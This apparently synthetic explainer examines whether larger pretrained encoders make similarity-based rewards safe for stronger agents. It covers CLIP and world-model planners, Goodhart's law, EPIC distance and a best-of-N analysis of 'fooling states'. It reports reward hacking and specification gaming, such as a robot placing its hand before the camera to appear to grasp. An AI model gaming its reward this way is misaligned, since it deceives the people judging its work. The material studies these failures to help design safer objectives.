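# Do larger pretrained encoders make embedding-based objectives safe for more capable agents?

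## What is an embedding-based objective, and what would make one safe?

An embedding-based objective gives an agent its goal as a similarity score. A neural network, the encoder, turns an image or a text into a list of numbers called its embedding. The designer supplies the goal as a sentence or a picture, the encoder embeds that too, and the agent earns more reward the closer the embedding of its current state is to the embedding of the goal. The encoder usually comes from a large training run on other data. It stays frozen, meaning that its weights do not change while the agent learns or plans. Researchers have used such objectives to train simulated humanoids and to control real robot arms.

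Larger encoders have given more accurate scores in some tests. Whether that is enough to make the objective safe depends on how strongly the agent optimizes the score and what ways of raising it the agent finds.

### How an encoder places images and captions

A digital image is a list of numbers, but the distance between two such lists is a poor measure of how much the images' content differs, because shifting the camera slightly changes nearly every number. An encoder turns the image into a different list, one in which distance is supposed to track content. Many current encoders cut the image into square patches, process the patches together, and output either one vector for the whole image or one vector per patch. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (Mylonas and Spyropoulos, 2026) uses I-JEPA, which outputs one vector per patch. I-JEPA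 divides an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 256 patches and gives each patch 1,280 numbers, for a total of 327,680.

A neural network has to be trained to give similar inputs nearby vectors. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced the best-known method, CLIP, and trained it on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. CLIP is a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, whose output vectors have the same number of dimensions and so can be compared directly. Each training step takes a batch of $N$ images with their $N$ captions and computes the similarity of every image to every caption. Training raises the similarity of the $N$ true pairs and lowers that of the other $N^2 - N$ pairings. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each step compared the true pairs with about a billion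 false ones.

*Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, writes out the penalty. In slightly different notation, for image $i$ it is

$$L_i = -\log \frac{\exp(c_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(c_{ij}/\tau)}$$

where $c_{ij}$ is the similarity between image $i$ and caption $j$, and $\tau$ is a scaling number that training also adjusts. The fraction is the probability that the model puts on the right caption out of the $N$ on offer. A second penalty of the same form asks for the right image given a caption, and the total loss averages the two.

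The loss falls when the embeddings capture what distinguishes one internet caption from another. It doesn't measure whether a robot has finished a task or how much of the task remains. The embeddings may still be very useful as a reward, but only as a by-product of this training.

### The two usual objectives

With a text goal, the standard score is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, define the reward for a state $s$ as

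$$R_{\text{CLIP}}(s) = \frac{g \cdot x(s)}{\|g\| \, \|x(s)\|}$$

where $g$ is the embedding of a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling" and $x(s)$ is the embedding of a rendered image of the state. The agent then learns by reinforcement learning, that is, by trying actions and shifting towards those that bring more reward.

With an image goal, the usual score is a distance, which the agent tries to make small. It often comes together with a world model, a network that predicts what the agent will observe after given actions. The system in Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *DINO-WM*, predicts embeddings directly and never needs to draw the future image. Its cost for a sequence of actions is

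$$C = \|\hat{z}_T - z_g\|^2$$

where $\hat{z}_T$ is the predicted embedding after the last action and $z_g$ is the embedding of the goal image. The encoder is DINOv2, which learned from images without captions. A planner searches for a cheap sequence: it samples many candidates at random, runs each through the world model, keeps the ones with the lowest cost, samples again near those, and repeats. In the usual set-up the agent carries out only the first part of the winning plan, looks again, and replans. Some systems change the distance. *V-JEPA 2* (2025), which describes a video encoder and a robot planner on top of it, sums absolute differences instead of squared ones.

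The toy example below uses invented three-dimensional vectors to show how both scores behave. The goal's embedding is $(2, 1, 2)$, and the encoder maps each image to the vector beside it.

| Image | Embedding | Cosine similarity to goal | Squared distance to goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot kneeling | (2, 2, 1) | 0.89 | 2 |
| Robot standing | (−1, 2, 2) | 0.44 | 10 |
| Robot slumped over a crate | (2, 1, 3) | 0.98 | 1 |

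For the kneeling robot, the products sum to $4 + 2 + 2 = 8$. Both vectors have length 3, so the cosine is $8/9$. The squared distance is $0 + 1 + 1 = 2$. Kneeling scores better than standing on both measures, as it should, but the slumped robot scores better still, and nothing in either formula prevents this. Whether real encoders produce such vectors, and whether an agent would come across them, are empirical questions.

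### Why people want such objectives

The alternatives are to write a reward by hand or learn one from people. The standard simulated humanoid comes with a reward for standing up, based on the height of its center of mass. Nobody had supplied a formula for kneeling, doing the splits or sitting in the lotus position, and it is not obvious what one would look like. Human ratings can fill the gap, but they are expensive. Rocamonde and colleagues needed one sentence per task and no human labels for training, though they used human labels afterwards to check the results.

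Goal images have a similar appeal. Zhou and colleagues could give their system a new target by showing it a different image, without demonstrations or a reward model. *Aim Short to Reach Far* (2026) describes this method as a common way to turn a pretrained world model into a controller. For goals written as text, *MARVL* (2026), a paper on robot manipulation, calls the CLIP score a common choice when researchers add a reward from a vision-language model to a task's own reward.

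### Proxy reward, true reward and reward hacking

The similarity score is a proxy reward, which is the reward the agent optimizes. The true reward is how good the outcome is by the standard of the people who set the goal. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) models this with a designer who has preferences over outcomes, an agent that receives only an approximation of those preferences, and an environment that turns the agent's behavior into an outcome. The paper calls a reward consequentialist if it depends only on the outcome and not on how the agent got there. Both formulas above are consequentialist because they score only an image of a state.

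A sensible proxy can still go wrong. Someone who wants shorter commutes might reward a traffic controller for average vehicle speed, because in ordinary traffic higher speeds go with shorter commutes. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses this example and defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward over the states and actions of some base policy, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward below what the base policy achieved. The correlation requirement excludes cases such as an agent that maximizes the exact opposite of what people want, which does badly but has not hacked a reasonable proxy. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) had earlier given the first formal definition, in which optimizing an imperfect proxy leads to poor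 performance on the true reward. Here, reward hacking has a slightly broader meaning and includes any behavior that raises the proxy while the true reward stays flat or falls.

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (*Specification gaming*, 2020) collected around 60 examples of specification gaming. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. Krakovna and colleagues add that better agents may need better objectives, because a strong learning algorithm might find an intricate solution far from the intended one, while a weaker algorithm would miss it and end up closer to what the designer wanted.

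Optimization pressure is how hard a system searches or trains against its proxy. One way to measure it in a search is to count the samples scored. The robot planner in *V-JEPA 2* scored 800 candidates in each of ten rounds before every action, or 8,000 in all. For a trained policy, a common measure is how far it has moved from its starting point, often in KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. These measures do not convert neatly into each other, so pressure is hard to compare across experiments.

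The general worry is known as Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. The economist Charles Goodhart's original remark, made in 1975 about monetary policy, was that statistical regularities tend to break down once somebody uses them for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with rewording the remark and Marilyn Strathern with making it popular. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems facing agents that are part of the world they act on, lists four mechanisms behind the law, two of which bear directly on similarity scores. In *regressional* Goodhart, the proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal, as when a basketball coach picks players by height alone. In *extremal* Goodhart, hard optimization leads outside the range where the correlation held. The law does not specify how much a particular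 proxy can be optimized before it stops tracking the goal.

### Accuracy and safety are different properties

An encoder that gives accurate rewards does not necessarily give safe ones, because accuracy is measured only on states that somebody has collected. People judge which state is better in each of many pairs, and accuracy is how often the proxy agrees with them. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), a study of rewards for language models, defines accuracy this way and stresses that it is specific to a particular distribution of pairs. The same proxy can therefore have a different accuracy on a different distribution. Measures based on correlation also depend on which states are chosen.

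Safety, as the word is used here, concerns the state that the optimizer picks. Write $R$ for the true reward and $\hat{R}$ for the proxy, and let $\hat{s}$ be the state with the highest $\hat{R}$ among those that the agent can reach and its search can find. The quantity of interest is the shortfall

$$\max_s R(s) - R(\hat{s})$$

with the maximum taken over states the agent can reach. This follows *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, which argues that average error is the wrong thing to look at once a system optimizes a learned reward. What counts is the error at the optimizer's choice. The survey has language models in mind, but nothing in the formula depends on that.

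In the toy example, an evaluator who had collected only the kneeling and standing images would find the proxy 100% accurate. If slumped poses made up one in 100,000 of the states the evaluator samples from, a random test set of 1,000 states would contain none of them about 99% of the time. An agent that could find the slumped pose would still settle on it.

A low shortfall can also result from a weak optimizer. The same frozen encoder might be safe with a planner that tries 100 action sequences and unsafe with one that tries a million, so calling an encoder safe makes little sense without naming the agent. For most purposes, an objective is safe enough if it leads to states the designer would accept, even if they aren't the best possible. Lindner, Tan and colleagues (2023) summarize their own team's CLIP humanoid work in *VLM-RM*. They call robustness to optimization pressure the first major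 open question about the method, and say they do not propose using the basic scheme alone to align powerful AI systems.

### Three places where things go wrong

An omission occurs when the goal or the camera view leaves out something that matters. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. This fooled the people judging it. Rocamonde and colleagues moved the camera in their humanoid simulation because the original view could make some tasks impossible to evaluate. They also warn that a short text may not contain enough of what the person intends. A larger encoder can't help if a good state and a bad state produce the same image, because any encoder will give both the same vector.

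A scoring error occurs when an image contains everything relevant but the embedding still scores it wrongly. *MARVL* reports that CLIP embeddings of robot scenes from five tasks, seen from three viewpoints, cluster by viewpoint and not by task. Mylonas and Spyropoulos give a clearer example, in which a ball must pass through a doorway to reach a goal in the next room. Embedding distance can favor positions just across the wall from the goal because they look similar to it, even though they are far from it by any route the ball can take. They computed these distances from rendered images of real positions, so a faulty world model could not have caused the error. The goal image itself still has distance zero, but the states short of it can be ranked wrongly, which matters most to a planner that looks only a few steps ahead.

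Agents that plan with a world model also face prediction errors, because the planner scores an imagined state and the actions may lead to a different one. *V-JEPA 2* reports that these errors accumulate over longer predictions. It also reports that when the robot's base is out of the frame, the model cannot reliably infer which direction an action will move the arm. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked. An agent that learns by acting in a simulator and scoring the resulting images, like the CLIP humanoid, does not face these prediction errors. For planners, prediction errors can be hard to separate from scoring errors, since a world model that predicts embeddings can only predict what the embeddings encode.

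Rocamonde and colleagues found CLIP rewards remarkably robust once the model was large enough, and they expect larger and more capable models to overcome most of the limitations they met. But Marklund and colleagues, writing about fixed consequentialist objectives in general, argue that a sufficiently capable agent pursuing one in a complex environment tends to cause a catastrophe, and that avoiding this means constraining the agent's capabilities.

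## Do larger pretrained models give more accurate rewards?

Larger pretrained models have given more accurate rewards in most tests so far. Two papers from 2023 trained agents on rewards from CLIP models of several sizes, and in both, the larger models' rewards were more accurate and produced better agents. Comparisons from 2026 find the same tendency, with exceptions, and also find that a small model with suitable training data can beat a much larger one without it. All of these results come from agents with a limited training budget, so they are better evidence about accuracy than about safety.

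### Teaching a humanoid poses from sentences

Rocamonde and colleagues started with two small control problems that come with a true reward. In CartPole the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and in MountainCar it drives a car up a hill. The CLIP score for "pole vertically upright on top of the cart" was highest when the pole stood upright, and agents learned the task from it. In MountainCar with the simulator's plain graphics, the score peaked in roughly the right place but was so poorly shaped elsewhere that the researchers could not train a successful agent. After they gave the mountain and the car realistic textures, agents succeeded every time at most settings of the method.

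The main experiment used a simulated humanoid. The researchers chose eight poses, wrote one sentence describing each, and trained agents for 10 million steps in episodes of 100 steps. For each pose, they trained with four random seeds and kept the checkpoint (a saved copy of the agent) with the highest CLIP reward. One author then watched 100 episodes and counted an episode as a success if the robot held the pose for at least half of it. Choosing the checkpoint by CLIP reward makes the test stricter, because the highest-scoring checkpoint is the one most likely to have learned to raise the score without holding the pose.

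Five poses reached 100%: kneeling, the lotus position, standing up, raising both arms and doing the splits. Hands on hips reached 64%. Standing on one leg and crossing the arms stayed at 0%, and further work on the prompts and settings brought no major improvement. The researchers suspect that standing on one leg may be impossible in this simulator because the humanoid has round feet. Hands on hips and crossed arms look much like ordinary standing, and the researchers think CLIP could not distinguish them from it.

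The agent's success depended heavily on how the scene was rendered. With the simulator's original colors, the kneeling agent succeeded in 36% of episodes. More realistic colors for the robot and the background raised this to 91%, and a better camera position raised it to 100%. Rocamonde and colleagues suggest that realistic images are closer to the ones CLIP saw in training. If so, an encoder's accuracy as a reward depends on how the scene looks, even within a single task.

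### Goal-baseline regularization

An image of a kneeling robot also shows a floor and a background, and these affect its embedding too. Rocamonde and colleagues tried to remove such influences with a second sentence, the baseline, which describes the scene without the goal. For "a humanoid robot kneeling" the baseline is "a humanoid robot". Let $g$, $b$ and $x$ be the embeddings of the goal, the baseline and the image, each scaled to length 1, and let $L$ be the line through $b$ and $g$. The new reward is

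$$R_{\text{reg}} = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\alpha \,\text{proj}_L x + (1-\alpha)\,x - g\|^2$$

where $\text{proj}_L x$ is the point on the line nearest to $x$, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correction. At $\alpha = 0$ this is the ordinary cosine similarity, because $\|x - g\|^2 = 2 - 2\,x \cdot g$ for vectors of length 1. For other values it helps to split the squared distance into a part along the line and a part at right angles to it:

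$$\|\text{proj}_L x - g\|^2 + (1-\alpha)^2\,\|x - \text{proj}_L x\|^2$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, differences at right angles to the line count a quarter as much as before, and with $\alpha = 1$ they don't count at all.

This removes noise, but it also makes the reward penalize images less for differing from the goal in ways the two sentences leave out. Rocamonde and colleagues say they cannot be sure that the line captures everything relevant, so they left $\alpha$ adjustable. The correction made the reward more accurate for kneeling at every model size, with the largest gains for small models. The three poses that had failed still failed with the correction, and larger values of $\alpha$ made the agents worse at them. The five successes all used $\alpha = 0$.

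### Four CLIP models on one pose

The size test covered only kneeling. Rocamonde and colleagues compared four CLIP models, from smallest to largest RN50, ViT-L-14, ViT-H-14 and ViT-bigG-14, which was the largest publicly available CLIP model at the time. They measured each model's accuracy on a set of labelled images and trained agents against each model from two random seeds.

The EPIC distance between the CLIP reward and the human labels shrank smoothly, by a roughly constant amount each time the model grew by a constant factor. But agents' success rate was 0% with each of the three smaller models and 100% with the largest. The researchers note that the exact point at which an agent starts to succeed is hard to predict from the smooth curve. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use such a curve as a safety measure, because a sudden failure may also be hard to predict from it.

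The test also cannot separate the effect of size from that of training. RN50 is one of the original CLIP models, while the other three come from OpenCLIP, an open reproduction trained on a different and larger collection of images. Rocamonde and colleagues describe the better reward models as larger ones "trained with more compute and data". The result is striking, but four models, one pose and two seeds are weak evidence for a scaling law. The team also saw some behavior resembling reward hacking in preliminary runs with smaller CLIP models, and it disappeared with bigger ones.

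### What EPIC distance averages over

The usual way to test a learned reward is to train an agent on it and watch its behavior. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave et al., 2020) points out that a bad reward can pass this test. Suppose people prefer state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. An agent will go to A under either ranking, so the learned reward passes. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent will go to C, the worst of the three. Similarly, when a humanoid trained on CLIP's reward kneels, this shows that CLIP ranked the best of the states the agent explored correctly, but it gives little evidence about the order of the rest.

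Their alternative, EPIC distance, compares two reward functions directly:

$$D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_1, R_2) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \sqrt{1 - \rho\big(C(R_1),\, C(R_2)\big)}$$

Here $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation over a chosen collection of transitions, each consisting of a state $s$, an action $a$ and the next state $s'$. The distance runs from 0 for perfect correlation to 1 for perfect anticorrelation. A correlation of 0.9 gives a distance of 0.22, and a correlation of 0.5 gives 0.5. The function $C$ puts each reward into a standard form first:

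$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

The capital letters stand for randomly drawn states and actions, and $\gamma$ is the factor by which the agent discounts later rewards. This step is needed because two rewards can differ but favor the same behavior. For example, a designer can add a bonus for moving towards promising states and an equal penalty for moving away from them without changing which policy is best. The standard form cancels such additions.

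*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) criticizes this step. Because EPIC draws $S$ and $S'$ independently, it evaluates a learned reward on transitions unlike any in the reward's training data, where its values may be inaccurate. The objection doesn't affect the humanoid test, because the CLIP reward depends only on the state the agent has reached, and converting such a reward to the standard form only subtracts a constant. The comparison therefore reduces to the correlation between the CLIP score and a human label, which is 1 for kneeling and 0 for not kneeling. Rocamonde and colleagues show that this correlation equals the difference in average score between kneeling images and the others, multiplied by the standard deviation of the labels and divided by that of the scores.

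A gap between averages can hide a rare, large error like the slumped robot's score in the earlier toy example. In an invented set of 10,000 images, 5,000 show kneeling and score 0.30, 4,999 show something else and score 0.20, and one non-kneeling image scores 0.35. The correlation between score and kneeling is above 0.999 and the EPIC distance is about 0.015, both excellent, yet the image with the highest score doesn't show kneeling.

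So the choice of states in the average matters. For the humanoid, Rocamonde and colleagues took the best training run with the largest CLIP model, collected images from every checkpoint of that run, and had an author label them. The set includes states that one agent reached while optimizing the largest model's score, which is better than a set of random poses. The smaller models were evaluated on the same images, so their EPIC distances do not include errors at the states their own agents sought out. None of the four distances covers states that only a stronger agent would reach.

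Gleave and colleagues make the dependence on coverage explicit in a theorem. Suppose an agent optimizes the proxy $\hat{R}$ perfectly. For a finite set of states and actions, the true reward it loses, compared with an agent that optimizes the true reward $R$ perfectly, is at most

$$\frac{16\,K\,\|R\|_2}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\text{EPIC}}(R, \hat{R})$$

The number $K$ must be large enough that, at every time step, no transition is more than $K$ times as frequent under either optimal policy as it is in the test data. If the proxy's optimal policy has a 50% chance of making a particular transition at some time step, and that transition makes up one in 100,000 of the test data, $K$ is at least 50,000. If the test data lack that transition, no finite $K$ is large enough and the theorem gives no bound. The bound is also loose. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the loss can never exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$,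 so the theorem adds information only if $16K\|R\|_2 D_{\text{EPIC}}$ is below 1. A small EPIC distance therefore guarantees safety under optimization only if we already know roughly which transitions the optimized policy will make.

### Thresholded rewards in a house and on a phone

A second team, at Google DeepMind, tested CLIP rewards in two quite different environments and turned the similarity score into a yes-or-no reward. Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, compare the agent's current view with the goal sentence $l$ and with a set of other goal sentences from the same environment. If $c(s, l)$ is the cosine similarity between the view and a sentence, the model's probability for the goal is

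$$p(s, l) = \frac{\exp(c(s,l)/\tau)}{\sum_{l'} \exp(c(s,l')/\tau)}$$

and the agent receives a reward of 1 if this exceeds a threshold $\beta$, and 0 otherwise. The fraction has the same form as the one in CLIP's training loss, so the reward asks the encoder for something close to its original job.

The humanoid earned slightly more reward for every increase in similarity, at every step. In Baumli and colleagues' design, by contrast, an episode ends at the first reward, and a score far above the threshold earns no more than one just above it. The agent therefore has no reason to push the similarity to extremes, but it can still look for the quickest false positive.

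One environment, Playhouse, is a simulated home in which the agent finds objects, lifts them or places them next to other objects. The other, AndroidEnv, is an emulated phone on which the agent must open a named app, from a set of ten common apps or a larger set with fifty more. The agents trained only on the CLIP reward, and the researchers recorded the true reward separately.

The size comparison covered CLIP models from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters, all in Playhouse. Each model was first tested on the same recorded episodes for precision, the share of rewarded states that met the goal, and recall, the share of goal states that earned a reward. Larger models did better on the two measures combined. This improvement carried over to training, where agents rewarded by larger models earned more true reward on held-out goals. The models used two different image encoder designs, however,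 so design varied along with size.

Baumli and colleagues also looked for reward hacking. The CLIP reward stayed somewhat higher than the true reward, as one would expect from an imperfect classifier, but the two rose together. They saw no point "within the training budget" at which the true reward fell while the CLIP reward kept climbing, though a longer run or a stronger learning algorithm might have reached one. The wording of the goal also mattered. On the phone tasks, a description of a screenshot of the app worked better as a prompt than an instruction to open the app, perhaps because captions on the internet are usually descriptions.

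### Robot reward models in 2026

Most newer comparisons use generative vision-language models, which write answers to questions about images or video. The reward is a grade that the model writes or a number from an added output layer, not a distance between two embeddings, so these are not strictly embedding-based objectives. But the models are still large pretrained networks that stay fixed while an agent optimizes against them, so these comparisons are the best available evidence on whether the trend from 2023 continued.

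*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker et al., 2026) tested 22 such models on 2,831 videos of real robots. Each video came with a task description, and the models graded the robot's progress from 1 (no progress) to 5 (complete). Two of the models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, were trained for the paper on about 45,000 graded episodes. The table shows how far some of the models' grades were from the correct ones, on average. In the RoboArena part of the test, the correct grades come from people who set tasks for robots and watched them succeed and fail.

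| Model | Parameters | Error, all videos | Error, RoboArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 8 billion | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | undisclosed | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | undisclosed | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 4 billion | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | undisclosed | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 8 billion | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 30 billion | 0.903 | 0.993 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 4 billion | 1.032 | 0.929 |

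The 8-billion-parameter specialist came first. The smaller one came fourth overall, behind two OpenAI models, and second on RoboArena among the models in the table. The specialists did well partly because their training videos come from the same collection of robot datasets as the test videos, though with different task descriptions. GPT-5 mini may also have had an advantage, because Lee and colleagues used it to help write and filter the graded examples before a person checked the test set. On RoboArena, where the grades originally came from people, its lead over the untrained Qwen3-VL 8B disappears.

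More accurate grades produced better robots. In simulation, Lee and colleagues trained agents on three tasks using reward models of varying quality and found a correlation of 0.83 between a model's accuracy and the agent's final success. On a real robot arm, they compared their 8-billion-parameter model with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for robotics that came 11th in the ranking. The arm initially succeeded in 5% of attempts at moving a toy monkey onto a towel and 10% at opening a drawer. Training with their model's grades raised these rates to 50% and 80%, while training with Gemini's grades resulted in 10% and 45%. Training with a person's grades resulted in 75% and 90%. Gemini's errors included a top grade for a drawer that was still closed.

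### Size or training data?

The cleanest evidence on size comes from comparing models in the same family, which differ in little else. In Lee and colleagues' ranking, the error of the older Qwen2.5-VL family falls from 1.607 at 3 billion parameters to 1.172 at 7 billion, 1.137 at 32 billion and 0.991 at 72 billion, with the largest drop at the first step. The newer Qwen3-VL family improves from 4 to 8 billion parameters but stops improving at 30 billion. The 30-billion model is an imperfect test of size, because it is a mixture-of-experts network that uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for any one token. OpenAI's models don't follow the pattern either, since GPT-5 mini beat GPT-5, and the later GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 both did worse than GPT-5.

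A larger reward model also helped outside robotics. *PromptEcho* (2026) trained an image generator by reinforcement learning with the same data and settings, once with rewards from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and once with rewards from a 32-billion-parameter one. In head-to-head comparisons of images, the generator's net advantage over its starting point was 26.8 percentage points with the larger reward model and 18.3 with the smaller one. The larger model also gave better results on three of four public benchmarks. In *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026), agents trained on four simulated robot-arm tasks did much better when GPT-5.5 or GPT-4.1 judged success than when an open 8-billion-parameter model did. But those models differ in many ways, so size is only one possible explanation.

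The special training mattered about as much as model size in *RoboReward*. Going from 4 to 8 billion parameters cut the error by 0.14 without the special training and by 0.18 with it, while the special training cut the error by 0.19 at 4 billion parameters and by 0.23 at 8 billion. The kind of data used in that training mattered more than either. Robot datasets consist mostly of successes, so Lee and colleagues made artificial failures by pairing a video with an instruction that the robot had not carried out or by cutting the video short. When they left these out, the 4-billion-parameter model's error rose from 0.845 to 1.450, much worse than the 1.032 it had before any special training. This matters because agents fail often during training, and a reward model trained mostly on successes is poorly prepared to recognize failure.

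Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, used a similar method on a larger scale. They fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL to estimate progress and compare pairs of recordings, using more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, including many failed attempts. Their model ordered recordings by quality 14% better on average than the strongest earlier reward models and was 32% better at telling successes from weaker attempts.

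*Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares that specialist with general Qwen3-VL models without special training, which had 8 or 32 billion parameters depending on the group of tasks. Robot policies trained inside a learned world model, with rewards from one judge or the other. In the better of two world models, the average success rate rose from 43.4% to 54.5% with the general judges and to 53.2% with the specialist, even though the specialist's training data had included the benchmark. In the other world model, the specialist was ahead by about one point. A third judge, trained on only ten demonstrations per group of tasks, left the policies worse than they were before, so special training has to be broad to be useful. Even the 32-billion-parameter model was unreliable on one group of tasks, where almost four in ten of the attempts it marked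 as successes were failures.

*RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests more specific abilities on 35 manipulation tasks and finds that model size only partly predicts performance. Larger versions of a model improved on some judgments and got worse on others, and models built on the same base network performed differently after different training. Some models that tracked forward progress well did badly when the robot undid its own work. In one example, the estimated progress kept rising while the video played backwards. A single accuracy figure based on successful demonstrations would not show this failure.

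*Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (Char, Domingo-Enrich and Balestriero, 2026) is the closest thing to a controlled experiment on CLIP itself. It trained 30 combinations of five image encoders and six text encoders, each on two sets of image-caption pairs. It tested them on tasks such as labelling an image by the caption with the highest cosine similarity, which is the same calculation as the CLIP reward. On the larger dataset, total parameter count explained only about 31% of the variation in performance. Larger image encoders mostly helped. Larger text encoders helped up to a point and then hurt, because they overfitted the captions. One combination matched a standard CLIP model's performance with 55% fewer parameters. Stronger regularization of the text encoder removed the harm, so the problem is how these models are trained rather than their size itself. These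 were also small models trained on at most about 12 million pairs, so overfitting was a greater risk than for the largest CLIP models, which are trained on billions. The result is still relevant to text goals, because the text encoder produces the goal's embedding.

### How hard the agents pushed

The agents in these experiments varied widely in how much they could search. The humanoid had the most freedom, with 10 million steps, or 100,000 episodes, to find any pose its joints allowed. The real robot arm in *RoboReward* had 6,000 steps, or about 86 full-length episodes. Its learning algorithm could adjust only the random noise fed into an already trained policy, so it mostly chose among movements the policy had already learned. Wang and colleagues updated their policies at most 50 times. When search is this limited, a reward model can look reliable because the agent rarely leaves familiar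 behavior.

The results suggest that larger models usually gave more accurate rewards for short, visible tasks such as a pose, a moved object or an open app. The direct evidence for embedding-based objectives comes from four CLIP models tested on one pose and a handful of others tested in one simulated house. Rocamonde and colleagues warn that the risk of a wrong reward grows as tasks become harder to describe in a sentence, and they call independent monitoring of the trained agents crucial in practice. They leave robustness to optimization pressure to future work. Testing it would mean keeping the encoder fixed while giving the agent more steps, a better algorithm or a wider range of actions, and neither of the 2023 papers reports such an experiment.

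## How can more search find states where an accurate embedding is wrong?

More search improves the outcome when an encoder's errors are random noise, but it can ruin the outcome when a few very bad reachable states score very highly. An encoder can have almost the same measured accuracy in both cases.

Two examples with invented numbers show how this happens. Both use a simple search called best-of-N, in which the agent computes the proxy reward of $N$ random states and picks the state with the highest.

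### When the errors are random noise

The proxy reward of a state is $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the state's true value and $X$ is the encoder's error. Suppose that $V$ and $X$ are independent and normally distributed with mean 0, and that $V$ has standard deviation 1 and $X$ has standard deviation $\sigma$.

A high score is then partly value and partly luck. For a state with score $u$, the expected true value is

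$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = \frac{u}{1+\sigma^2}$$

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) derive a more general version of this formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They interpret it to mean that selection increases value and noise in proportion to their variances. With $\sigma = 0.75$, a state that scores 5 has an expected true value of 3.2.

To see what happens as $N$ grows, let $m_N$ be the average maximum of $N$ draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The proxy has standard deviation $\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}$, so the highest of $N$ scores averages $m_N\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}$. Putting this into the formula above gives

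$$\mathbb{E}[V_{\text{chosen}}] = \frac{m_N}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}$$

The factor $1/\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}$ is also the correlation between the proxy and the true value. The number $m_N$ keeps growing slowly with $N$, from about 2.5 for 100 states to 3.9 for 10,000 and 4.9 for a million. So more search always raises the expected true value, and a smaller error raises it at every $N$. Halving $\sigma$ from 0.75 to 0.375 raises the correlation from 0.80 to 0.94, and the state with the highest proxy value out of 10,000 then has an average true value of 3.6 instead of 3.1. If real encoders were like this, a stronger agent would need a larger and more accurate one.

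The noise doesn't dominate the top scores because extreme values of a normal distribution are so rare. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (Thomas and Kwa, 2023) points out that among draws at least 4 standard deviations above the mean, fewer than 1% are at least 5 above it. An error would have to be extraordinarily large to produce a top score alone, so the top-scoring states usually combine a fairly large value with a fairly large error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) describes the effect of normal errors as a very weak version of the law. The correlation between proxy and goal goes to zero among the highest-scoring states, but very slowly. As a group, those states are much better than average, but their scores are nearly equal, so the small differences between them are mostly noise.

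In a heavy-tailed distribution, very large values are much more common than in a normal distribution. If the errors are heavy-tailed and the true values are not, selecting for very high scores mostly finds states with large errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for errors that are independent of the true value. As the agent demands ever higher scores, the expected true value of the states that qualify falls back to that of a random state.

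### When a few states fool the encoder

Now suppose the noise stays at $\sigma = 0.75$, but one state in a million is a "fooling state" with a proxy reward of 10 and a true value of −100. Among ten million ordinary states, the highest proxy reward averages about 6.6, so an agent that comes across a fooling state will almost certainly pick it.

If fooling states make up a fraction $q$ of all states, the chance that $N$ random states include at least one is

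$$1 - (1-q)^N$$

When $q$ is one in a million, this probability is about 1% for 10,000 states, 63% for a million, and over 99.9% for ten million. The table compares the expected true value of the chosen state with and without fooling states.

| States searched | Noise only, correlation 0.94 | Noise only, correlation 0.80 | Correlation 0.80, with fooling states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
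| 1,000 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 3.5 | −6.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.6 | 3.9 | −62 |
| 10,000,000 | 5.0 | 4.2 | −100 |

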